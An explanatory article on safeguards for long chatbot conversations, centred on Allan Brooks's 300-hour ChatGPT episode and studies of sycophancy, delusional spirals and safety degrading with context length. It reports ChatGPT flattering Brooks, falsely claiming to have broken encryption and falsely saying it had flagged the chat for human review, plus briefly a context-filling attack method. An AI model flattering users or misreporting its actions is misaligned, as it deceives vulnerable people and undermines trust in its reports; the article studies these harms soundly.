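# Session limits, escalation triggers and outside fact checks for long conversations with AI chatbots

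## Long chatbot conversations and three proposed safeguards

Session limits, escalation triggers and outside checks are safeguards for people who talk with AI chatbots for hours at a time. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Some people use one for much of the day for weeks, and some have come to depend on it emotionally or to believe false things it encouraged. A session limit caps how long someone can use the chatbot at a stretch. An escalation trigger is a measured sign of rising risk that changes how the product behaves. An outside check compares a chatbot's claim with a source independent of the conversation. Interest in these safeguards grew in 2025, after press reports about users such as Allan Brooks.

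### The Brooks case

Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, a divorced father of three sons with no history of mental illness. Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed what happened to him from his exported chat history in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*, written for the New York Times and carried in full by the news site DT Next. By their count, he spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025, or about fourteen hours a day.

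The conversation began on 6 May with a children's video about the digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, then moved on to physics and remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, identifies this as the point where the replies went from fairly straightforward and accurate to flattering. Around midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world. He asked for a reality check more than fifty times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

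Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. By then the two had a theory, "Chronoarithmics", in which numbers "emerge" over time, and Lawrence was suggesting uses for it in logistics and cryptography. During the first week, Brooks hit the usage limit on the free version of ChatGPT, a commercial limit that a $20 monthly subscription lifted. When he wanted proof of the theory, the chatbot wrote real programs to attack standard encryption, made little headway, and then falsely reported success. Brooks now believed that he had to warn the world. He sent messages drafted by the chatbot to security professionals and to agencies including the US National Security Agency, and one mathematician at a federal agency wrote back to ask for proof. The chatbot told Brooks that the general silence showed how serious the findings were, and later that surveillance by a national security agency was "now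 probable". He was skipping meals and sleeping little, and his work suffered.

His friends did little to restrain him. The closest, whom he had known for twenty years, answered an early screenshot with "You might be onto something!" and got caught up in the story too.

It ended because the experts' silence kept bothering Brooks. He asked Lawrence once more whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used at work, which put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini had only this single message, with none of the earlier conversation. Brooks took its answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

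### What the model reads and what training rewards

A language model stores nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as the model can take in at once, and the model generates a continuation of this text, called the context. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they build on what came before, as an actor does in an improvised scene. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT wrote more than a million words and he wrote 90,000, so about eleven of every twelve words in the conversation came from the chatbot. A request for a reality check came after all this text, as another line in a story about a historic discovery.

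Opening a new chat doesn't fully clear the context when a chatbot has persistent memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI released a version that drew on past chats in February 2025 and turned it on by default, though users can switch it off. "When you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh," Toner told Hill and Freedman, who add that reports of delusional chats seemed to rise at about the time the feature arrived. The timing alone doesn't show that memory caused the rise, and ChatGPT's size (700 million weekly users by that August) would produce more reports anyway.

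Training, rather than context or memory, explains why the story grew more flattering. After a model has learned to predict text, the company asks people to rate its replies, then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. People tend to like being told that they are right or brilliant, so the model becomes sycophantic: it tends to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their own interests. In April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had to withdraw an update because users complained about its flattery. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a psychiatric paper on the mechanism by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), cites research in which leading models validated users 50% more than other people did, including in potentially harmful scenarios.

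Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting users to stay longer. An engagement-optimised product is one that its maker has trained or designed to increase how often and how long people use it. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society argue in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025) that when attention is the measure of success, replies that interrupt the user's absorption earn the least reward. People dispute whether this describes ChatGPT in May 2025. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read the Brooks transcript, speculated that Lawrence's cliffhangers might come from optimising for engagement. Andrea Vallone, then leading safety research at OpenAI, said that the company instead optimises for retention, meaning it wants people to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. That goal would favour a session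 limit, but it still targets how often people use the product, which is half of the definition of engagement optimisation.

### Dependence and delusion

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they keep relying on it for emotional needs despite harm, or when that reliance displaces other people and activities. A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which user and chatbot together reinforce a false belief. Stanford researchers who studied such exchanges describe the usual course in *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (Stanford HAI, 2026): a person puts forward a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model affirms it and sometimes helps build on it, and no one pushes back as a friend or therapist would.

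Dependence on a chatbot and false beliefs can occur separately. Someone may rely on a companion chatbot every evening without believing anything false about it or the world. This matters for the design of safeguards because checking a theorem against an outside source can help a man who thinks he has broken encryption, but it does not relieve loneliness.

Delusions and emotional attachment to a chatbot often overlap in practice. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed 17 cases reported in the press, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) sorts into three themes: spiritual awakenings or hidden truths, a sentient or god-like AI, and romantic or emotional attachment in which the user mistook the chatbot's fluency for love. Moore, Ong and colleagues (2026) coded the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the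 chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. That false claim can feed both a delusion and an attachment. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it cannot show how common any of this is. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would produce both harms. In it, the chatbot's tendencies and the user's own biases reinforce false beliefs, deepen the felt relationship and increase isolation. Their simulations show that such a loop can work in principle.

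Research on each harm is limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles, of which 36 dealt with dependence and only seven with delusions or psychosis. More than half of the dependence articles measured users at a single point in time and looked for correlations, mostly with questionnaires that nobody has validated against a clinical assessment. Six of the seven articles on delusions or psychosis were conceptual.

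Newspapers usually call the second harm "AI psychosis". Olisaeloka and colleagues use the phrase as a provisional label, but point out that it matches no existing diagnostic category and that the reported cases feature delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. Clinicians disagreed about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist, who met him in July after it was over, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

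### Who proposed what

The most concrete set of recommendations came from Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI and who read the whole Brooks conversation. Adler published an analysis in October 2025, which Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reported for Fortune. Companies, Adler argued, should

- nudge users to end long chats and start new ones;
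- run classifiers, programs that label a message or a conversation, and act on what they find;
- set a higher bar before the chatbot ends a reply with a follow-up question, since each question invites another turn;
- be honest with users about what the chatbot can and cannot do;
- staff their support teams with people trained for this kind of report.

The last item came directly from the transcript. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI about the harm he had suffered, most of the replies were generic, and some contained advice on personalisation settings.

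Session limits have the broadest backing. The mildest form is a break reminder, which suggests a pause and can be dismissed. The strictest is a hard stop, which ends or locks the conversation even if the user wants to continue. Vasan wanted companies to interrupt excessively long conversations, suggest sleep, and remind the user that the chatbot is not a superhuman intelligence. Olisaeloka and colleagues ask for break prompts and "sleep nudges" once a product detects intensive use, and suggest that clinicians agree structured limits with patients. OpenAI announced "gentle reminders during long sessions" in August 2025, and Chinese regulators have taken up long sessions too. Legislators have so far mostly required a different notice. New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Brooks already knew that Lawrence was software, and the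 University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* says that the evidence does not support the idea behind such reminders.

Escalation triggers appeal to people who think time limits are too crude. Singh and Garofalo want a product to respond to signs such as talk of self-harm, deepening despair or cues of psychosis. It should stop mirroring the delusion and direct the user to human support, such as a local crisis line, a community clinic or a licensed professional. An ordered set of responses like this, from a change of tone up to contact with another person, is called an escalation ladder. They also ask for audit trails that record when the system detected a risk and what it then did, so that independent reviewers can find the failures. The Stanford group proposes that developers add detection filters and that lawmakers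 set clear rules on escalation when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence, but concedes that privacy concerns may be an obstacle.

Outside fact checks have had fewer advocates than the other two safeguards, and none of Adler's five recommendations amounts to one. The case for them rests largely on how the Brooks episode ended. From the first night, Brooks tried to have the chatbot's claims checked, but he kept asking the chatbot itself, and the experts he wrote to did not answer. A product could get the outside check for the user by sending a large claim to a separate model, a search, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument) or a person.

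### Why build them outside the model

Another approach, which companies have already taken, is to train the model to behave better. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London posed as a delusional user with several chatbots, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed the conversation down, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. OpenAI points out that Brooks was talking to an earlier version of ChatGPT. Better training probably prevents more harm than any reminder.

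But good behaviour in the model is exactly what fails in a spiral. A safeguard is structural when the surrounding product carries it out, so that it acts even when the model behaves badly. The clearest illustration comes from the last days of the Brooks conversation. Once he had understood what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. The replies assured him that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that the case was up for human review. None of it was true. As Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, explains, ChatGPT had no means of triggering a review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether they were true. What Brooks got was text about an escalation, generated by the same process that had generated the text about encryption. (OpenAI did have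 classifiers that could have caught the flattery, Adler says, but nothing acted on their signal.)

Newer cases give some reason not to rely on better models alone. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT that allegedly led him to believe he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show the chatbot persisting after he said he feared he was delusional. No court has yet tested the claims.

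A safeguard outside the model can still fail, though. Each of Brooks's chats carried a fine-print warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and although the model could not remove the warning, it made no difference.

### The case against restricting everyone

Most heavy users come to no harm, and some of them benefit. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, but more than 99.9% of users would have to put up with a safeguard they don't need. The estimate comes from the company's own classifiers, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The estimate also doesn't show how many of these people were ill before they used the chatbot. Diel and colleagues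 describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. If that pattern holds more widely, some people use chatbots heavily to cope with problems that began elsewhere, and a limit would remove that way of coping without solving the problems.

Chatbots also benefit some users, though the benefits are harder to count. Diel and colleagues, whose review deliberately looked only for harms, caution against treating every bond with a chatbot as an illness, since users can find such bonds helpful. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* points to a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had kept them from attempting suicide. Those data are self-reported and date from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Losing access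 to a chatbot can also cause distress. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described the loss as something like the death of a loved one.

This objection is stronger when the safeguard puts a greater burden on people who did not need it. A break reminder or a suggestion to open a new chat takes only a click to dismiss. A wrong escalation is more harmful, since it may expose a private conversation to a stranger. The objection is strongest against a hard stop for everyone, because some of the people locked out late at night will have nobody else to talk to.

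## How harm grows with length

Brooks talked with the chatbot for about fourteen hours a day, 21 days in a row, and the transcript ran to a million words. Hours, days and words usually rise together, but a safeguard has to count one of them, and each may lead to a different kind of harm. If a chatbot becomes less safe as its context fills up, a cap on the length of the text would help, and a cap on minutes would help only indirectly. If the harm comes from lost sleep, a cap on time would help more than a cap on text. If people who are already in trouble talk more, neither cap would do much.

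### Safety training in a long context

Early chatbots had a crude, unintended session limit because they could take in only a small amount of text. The original ChatGPT could take in 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 3,000 words of English, so the start of a conversation dropped out of its context after a handful of exchanges. Some models now take in more than a million tokens (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026).

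In its post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

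The likely reason is that a language model adapts to patterns in the text it is given. This is how a chatbot picks up a user's tone and vocabulary, which most people find useful. Attackers exploit this by filling the context with examples of forbidden behaviour, which makes the model more likely to produce more of it. A long conversation in which the chatbot keeps agreeing supplies examples of agreement in much the same way, even when the user, like Brooks, isn't attempting an attack.

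In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave a model a stretch of up to 20 messages and had a second model judge its reply to the user. Then they added earlier messages from the same conversation, so that the history grew while the user's latest message stayed the same. With 350 extra messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

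Every 100 extra messages also raised the rate of delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, by about four percentage points. Replies that professed love or a special bond rose by about six. Those are large increases from starting rates of 15.6% and 11.1%. They remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation, so copying its own behaviour doesn't fully explain them. Length had no detectable effect on flattery, which fits the Brooks case, where ChatGPT was already flattering him on the first night.

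This evidence is limited because the researchers tested the effect of length on only one model, without persistent memory and with no user to react to the new replies. Only conversations that were already long have 350 earlier messages to add, so comparisons at that length rest on a narrower set of conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which used hostile simulated users, supports the same conclusion. The assistant's replies in that test kept getting less safe even when the users' messages became less harmful.

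Longer conversations don't make every model worse, though. Nicholls and colleagues varied the length of the conversation in their experiment with a simulated delusional user, mentioned in the previous section. One researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier ChatGPT model. The team gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by test messages such as one about a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human coders scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3.

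GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the conversation grew. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse. Grok 4.1 Fast had less room to worsen because it scored 1.65 with no history. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective in longer conversations, often by using the existing relationship, for example taking responsibility for earlier replies before directing Lee to help. These results come from one role-played transcript and, with few exceptions, a single reply to each test message. Still, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also found that the choice of model predicted unsafe replies better than anything else, and that the conversation's trajectory made a negligible difference.

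OpenAI reports progress with long conversations but says more work remains. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports over 95% reliability in longer conversations, on difficult cases the company selected. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so the two posts presumably describe different tests. The later post doesn't give the rates before and after the update. *DelusionEval* still found that GPT-5.4, which is newer than the 95% figure, got worse as conversations grew longer.

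Differences between models make it hard to design a limit. Cutting off old text would probably make a model like GPT-4o safer, but it could remove the history that makes a model like Claude Opus 4.5 cautious. Similarly, OpenAI says it passes short "safety summaries" from one conversation to the next because a request can look harmless without a record of what the user wrote the day before.

### A chatbot's consistency with itself

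Dohnány and colleagues tested their feedback loop between user and chatbot in simulations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group for users who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes further ones more likely, with an effect that fades with each turn. They estimated this effect separately for the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on its own later messages.

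The user's influence on the chatbot was by far the strongest at first, with a coefficient of 5.68 against 1.25 for the chatbot's influence on the user, but it halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on itself took two and a half turns to halve, and new delusional messages usually arrived before the effect of earlier ones had faded, so the effect accumulated. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion (1.09 on the log-odds scale). The other three influences raised the corresponding odds by between 27% and 48% (0.24 to 0.39). Self-influence multiplied the odds more than sevenfold in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, compared with only 2.8% of the users' messages.

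So the users tended to set off sudden jumps, and the chatbots kept the delusion going. This is the best argument for clearing the context. A chatbot's earlier messages can affect its later ones only through the context or persistent memory. Removing both immediately stops this influence, the strongest of the four, without anyone having to persuade the user of anything. Gemini's blunt answer to Brooks fits this, though Gemini was a different model as well as having a fresh context.

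Mehta and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they say that provoking delusions to study them would be unethical. They show that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages predict its later delusional messages better than the rest of the conversation history does. Other things that persist through part of a conversation, such as a role-play the user set up or an instruction stored in memory, could produce the same pattern. The labels are also noisy. When the labelling model marked a message as delusional, human raters agreed about 75% of the time for chatbot messages and 67% for users' messages. The sample includes only people who had fairly severe episodes.

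A new chat also gives the chatbot a fresh context only until the user brings the theory back. Because the user's messages have such a strong immediate effect, someone who opens with "let's continue our work on the theory" may restart the process with that one message. Whether they do so depends on what they still believe.

### What the user still believes

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of that belief. Their user is perfectly rational, which real users are not. The idea is that if even she can spiral, then nobody can put spirals down to careless thinking alone. She is unsure about a single question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of her conversation with the bot has four steps:

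1. The user states a view. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks a fact to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random, honestly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most supports the view that the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
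4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Then the next round starts.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 to 1. The user started out 50% confident of the falsehood, and the researchers counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever she became at least 99% confident of it. They first assumed a naive user, who takes every reply to be an honest random pick.

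The user almost never spiralled with an impartial bot, but she did in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of the bot's replies were sycophantic (π = 0.1), the rate of spiralling was significantly higher than with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement that puts π at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for real models. They also tested a bot that made up random facts regardless of her opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot, so agreeing with the user adds to the harm done by false information.

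Suppose the bot reports a fact that supports the falsehood. Such a fact would turn up with probability 3/5 if the falsehood were true and 2/5 if it were not. The first probability is 1.5 times the second, so Bayes' rule multiplies the user's odds in favour of the falsehood by 1.5. A fact pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. If the user began at 50% and the bot has reported n more supporting facts than opposing ones, the odds are now 1.5^n to 1.

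| Net confirmations | Odds for the false belief | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations therefore take her past 99%. An impartial bot would rarely produce them, because three in five of its replies point to the truth. The chance that replies confirming the falsehood ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)^12, which is less than 1%. With a sycophantic bot, what she says affects the evidence she gets. After five net confirmations she is 88% sure, so she voices the false view 88% of the time, and the bot then confirms it.

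The figure of eleven messages depends on the choice of 2/5 and 3/5, which the researchers say they fixed arbitrarily, so it shouldn't be read as a safe limit. With 0.45 and 0.55 instead, a user would need 23 net confirmations. A user who gave the false idea only a 10% chance at the start would need 17 even with the original numbers. In real conversations, too, confidence probably depends on how much agreement accumulates, and a long conversation leaves more room for it.

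Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was to stop the bot from inventing anything, so that it could flatter only by choosing among true facts. This made spirals rarer, but the rate still rose with sycophancy, because the bot could support a false view with replies that would all pass a fact check. In their model, when the user voices the false view, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A bot that can choose between two true facts finds a supporting one 64% of the time, because both point to the truth in only 36% of cases (3/5 × 3/5). With five facts to choose from, it would find one 92% of the time.

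The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is as she goes along. The forewarned user spiralled much less often than the naive one, but still more often than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π the rate fell, because such constant flattery was easy for her to detect. Combining the two remedies did not eliminate spirals either. Among forewarned users, a bot that flattered with selected truths caused more spirals than one that lied, and the researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to spot. Brooks also came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he continued the conversation.

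Clearing the context at a session limit would not help this user, because the bot in the model replies only to what she has just said. If the limit stops her after eight net confirmations, she comes back the next day 96% sure and needs only four more. The break helps if she hears evidence from elsewhere in the meantime. However, impartial facts of the same strength move her back by an average of only a fifth of a step each, so it would take about 40 of them to undo the eight confirmations.

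Real people forget things, get bored and talk to other people, so the model may make beliefs too durable. Mehta and colleagues' estimates look more hopeful. The chatbot's influence on the user halved in less than one turn, and the user's influence on herself halved in 2.4 turns. But their labels record what people wrote, and someone can stop writing about a belief without giving it up. Their data do support the loop itself, because their statistical model fitted the logs far worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. It may also be possible to weaken the loop without ending the session. In the simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), adjusting the chatbot's replies to a score of the user's last message reduced the escalation.

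### Sleep and company

Long sessions can also harm people by taking time from the rest of their lives. When Brooks spent fourteen hours a day with a chatbot, he had ten left for sleep, meals, work and his sons.

The evidence on sleep comes mainly from case reports collected in a narrative review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026). In one, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights of intensive conversation with GPT-4o, and needed hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication. In another, a 41-year-old man became paranoid after working longer and longer hours with AI tools and hardly sleeping. But the woman was also taking stimulants, and the man had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Mania also reduces the need for sleep, so a sleepless night with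 a chatbot can as easily be an early symptom of an episode as its cause.

These reports don't suggest a safe duration either. The review includes a survey of 36 cases from the media, in which serious outcomes followed anywhere from less than 48 hours to several months of use. Its 35 sources also include opinion articles and theoretical frameworks, so it is weaker evidence than a review of 35 empirical studies would be.

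In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) draw on older research on psychosis to argue that isolation sustains delusions by cutting people off from more ordinary explanations of what is happening to them. In terms of Chandra and colleagues' model, an isolated user has no other source for the 40 impartial facts. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man who talked to a chatbot called Noah for several hours a day and thought it was the only one who understood him. The chatbot also encouraged him to stop taking his antipsychotics. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and safer chatbot use, and helped him rebuild his human contacts. Because he received all of this help, it is impossible to tell from his case how much the renewed contact contributed.

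An hour of chatting at three in the morning disrupts sleep more than an hour at noon, even if the messages are identical. How much that hour isolates the user depends on whether they would otherwise be with friends or alone, which a product usually can't tell.

### Does time cause the harm?

The largest experiment on time spent with a chatbot and wellbeing came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

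People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. These differences remained after adjusting for their scores at the start. The link was strongest for dependence (a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale) and fairly weak for loneliness (0.03 on a four-point scale).

But participants in Fang and colleagues' study chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and lonely people may choose to talk more. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then feels lonelier and also talks to the chatbot more. The study collected the "starting" scores for dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so it misses any change in the first week. Average loneliness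 fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

The trial unintentionally changed how long people talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for people with text. At the same amount of use, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though one might expect it to do worse if more time were harmful in itself. This is a poor test of the effect of time, because the voice also changed the experience and the difference in use was under two minutes a day. The voices' advantage also faded among people who talked for longer.

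A bigger problem for anyone designing a session limit is that the trial's participants used the chatbot so little. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Brooks spent about thirty times as long as the heaviest user. A two-hour limit would not have affected any participant's typical day, so applying the trial's results to people who chat all day means assuming that the same trend continues far beyond the data.

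Other research suggests that the cause often runs the other way. Tong and colleagues cite findings that loneliness and negative emotions predict who starts talking to a chatbot, and in the study of adolescents described earlier, anxiety and depression came before dependence. Chatbots can also lengthen conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations in which the chatbot used certain tactics ran twice as long as those without them. The chatbot's behaviour could therefore cause both the length and the harm, and a timer would not change that behaviour.

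An escalation trigger can use length in any of these cases, as long as long use and harm tend to occur together. A session limit helps only if spending less time reduces harm. The most direct evidence available comes from replay experiments, in which researchers changed the length of the history and kept the user's message the same. These experiments show that some chatbots give worse replies after a long conversation, but not how much better off a person would be after a shorter one.

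## Choosing a session limit

Microsoft set the best-known early session limit in February 2023 because its Bing chatbot's replies got worse as conversations grew longer. People testing the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, found that it could turn hostile or declare its love for them. In a two-hour conversation, it urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long sessions of fifteen or more questions. On 17 February, it capped use at five exchanges per session and fifty per day, counting a question and its reply as one exchange. After the fifth exchange, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the caps to six per session and sixty per day. By June, they had reached thirty and 300.

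Anyone designing a session limit has to decide what to count, where to set the threshold, how long a pause must last to end a session, whether the count carries over across devices and products, who can change the limit, and what the product clears when a session ends.

### Limits since 2023

Most later limits have been on time, and most have been meant to protect children. Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and then to less, before a ban on open-ended chat for them took full effect on 25 November 2025. The company announced the ban that October after several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

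The California Legislature set the state's first rule in *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, which requires the operator of a companion chatbot to remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a reminder for adults too. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. But in the full text the reminder is in a separate sentence without that condition, so the duty applies even if the provider hasn't detected dependence.

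The draft rule in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) required providers to remind users to pause after two hours. The final rule only requires providers to remind users to pay attention to the time, and the reminder can appear in the conversation itself instead of a pop-up.

California then adopted a hard stop when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, CalMatters). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit under-18s must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these defaults, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before because it might have amounted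 to a ban on children using chatbots.

| Limit | What it counts | Threshold | Who it covers | Who can change it | Context and memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing chat, from February 2023 | Exchanges | 5 per session and 50 per day at first | Everyone | Microsoft | Context cleared after each session |
| Character.AI, October to November 2025 | Time | 2 hours per day, then less, then a ban | Under-18s | Character.AI | Not part of the limit |
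| SB 243, from January 2026 | Continuing interaction | Reminder at least every 3 hours | Known minors | Not specified | Not part of the limit |
| China's Interim Measures, from July 2026 | Continuous use | Reminder every 2 hours | All users of services for continuing emotional interaction | No opt-out provided | Not part of the limit |
| SB 1119, from July 2027 | Time | 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | Under-18s, by default | A parent | Memory off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |

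SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder, which will probably leave California with no required break reminders for minors from January to June 2027. SB 1119 sets 1 July 2027 for the new defaults but no date for the deletion, and a California law without a set date normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after its signing. A bill that kept the reminder might have filled the gap, but GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that it went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August.

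The deletion was probably a response to TechNet, a technology trade association, which had complained that the two laws would overlap. Companies can keep the reminders they have already built, but the three-hour interval won't return in July either, because SB 1119 requires "usage reminders" without saying how often. This will matter mainly when a parent lifts the one-hour limit, since sessions would otherwise end before a three-hour reminder appeared.

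### What to count

Clock time, from the first message of a session to the last, is the simplest measure of session length. It requires only two timestamps, and parents and regulators understand it. However, it includes time when the user is doing something else, such as cooking for twenty minutes between messages or going out for an hour while the chatbot works on a task.

Active time leaves out most of any long gap between messages. To measure it, a product might add up the gaps but count at most five minutes for each. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Brooks received a million words and wrote 90,000, reportedly over 300 hours. At ordinary speeds of 240 words a minute for reading and 40 for typing, that would take about 107 hours. He may have spent the rest thinking, rereading, waiting for replies or doing other things with the chat open. A timer that counted only typing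 would have recorded fewer than 38 hours.

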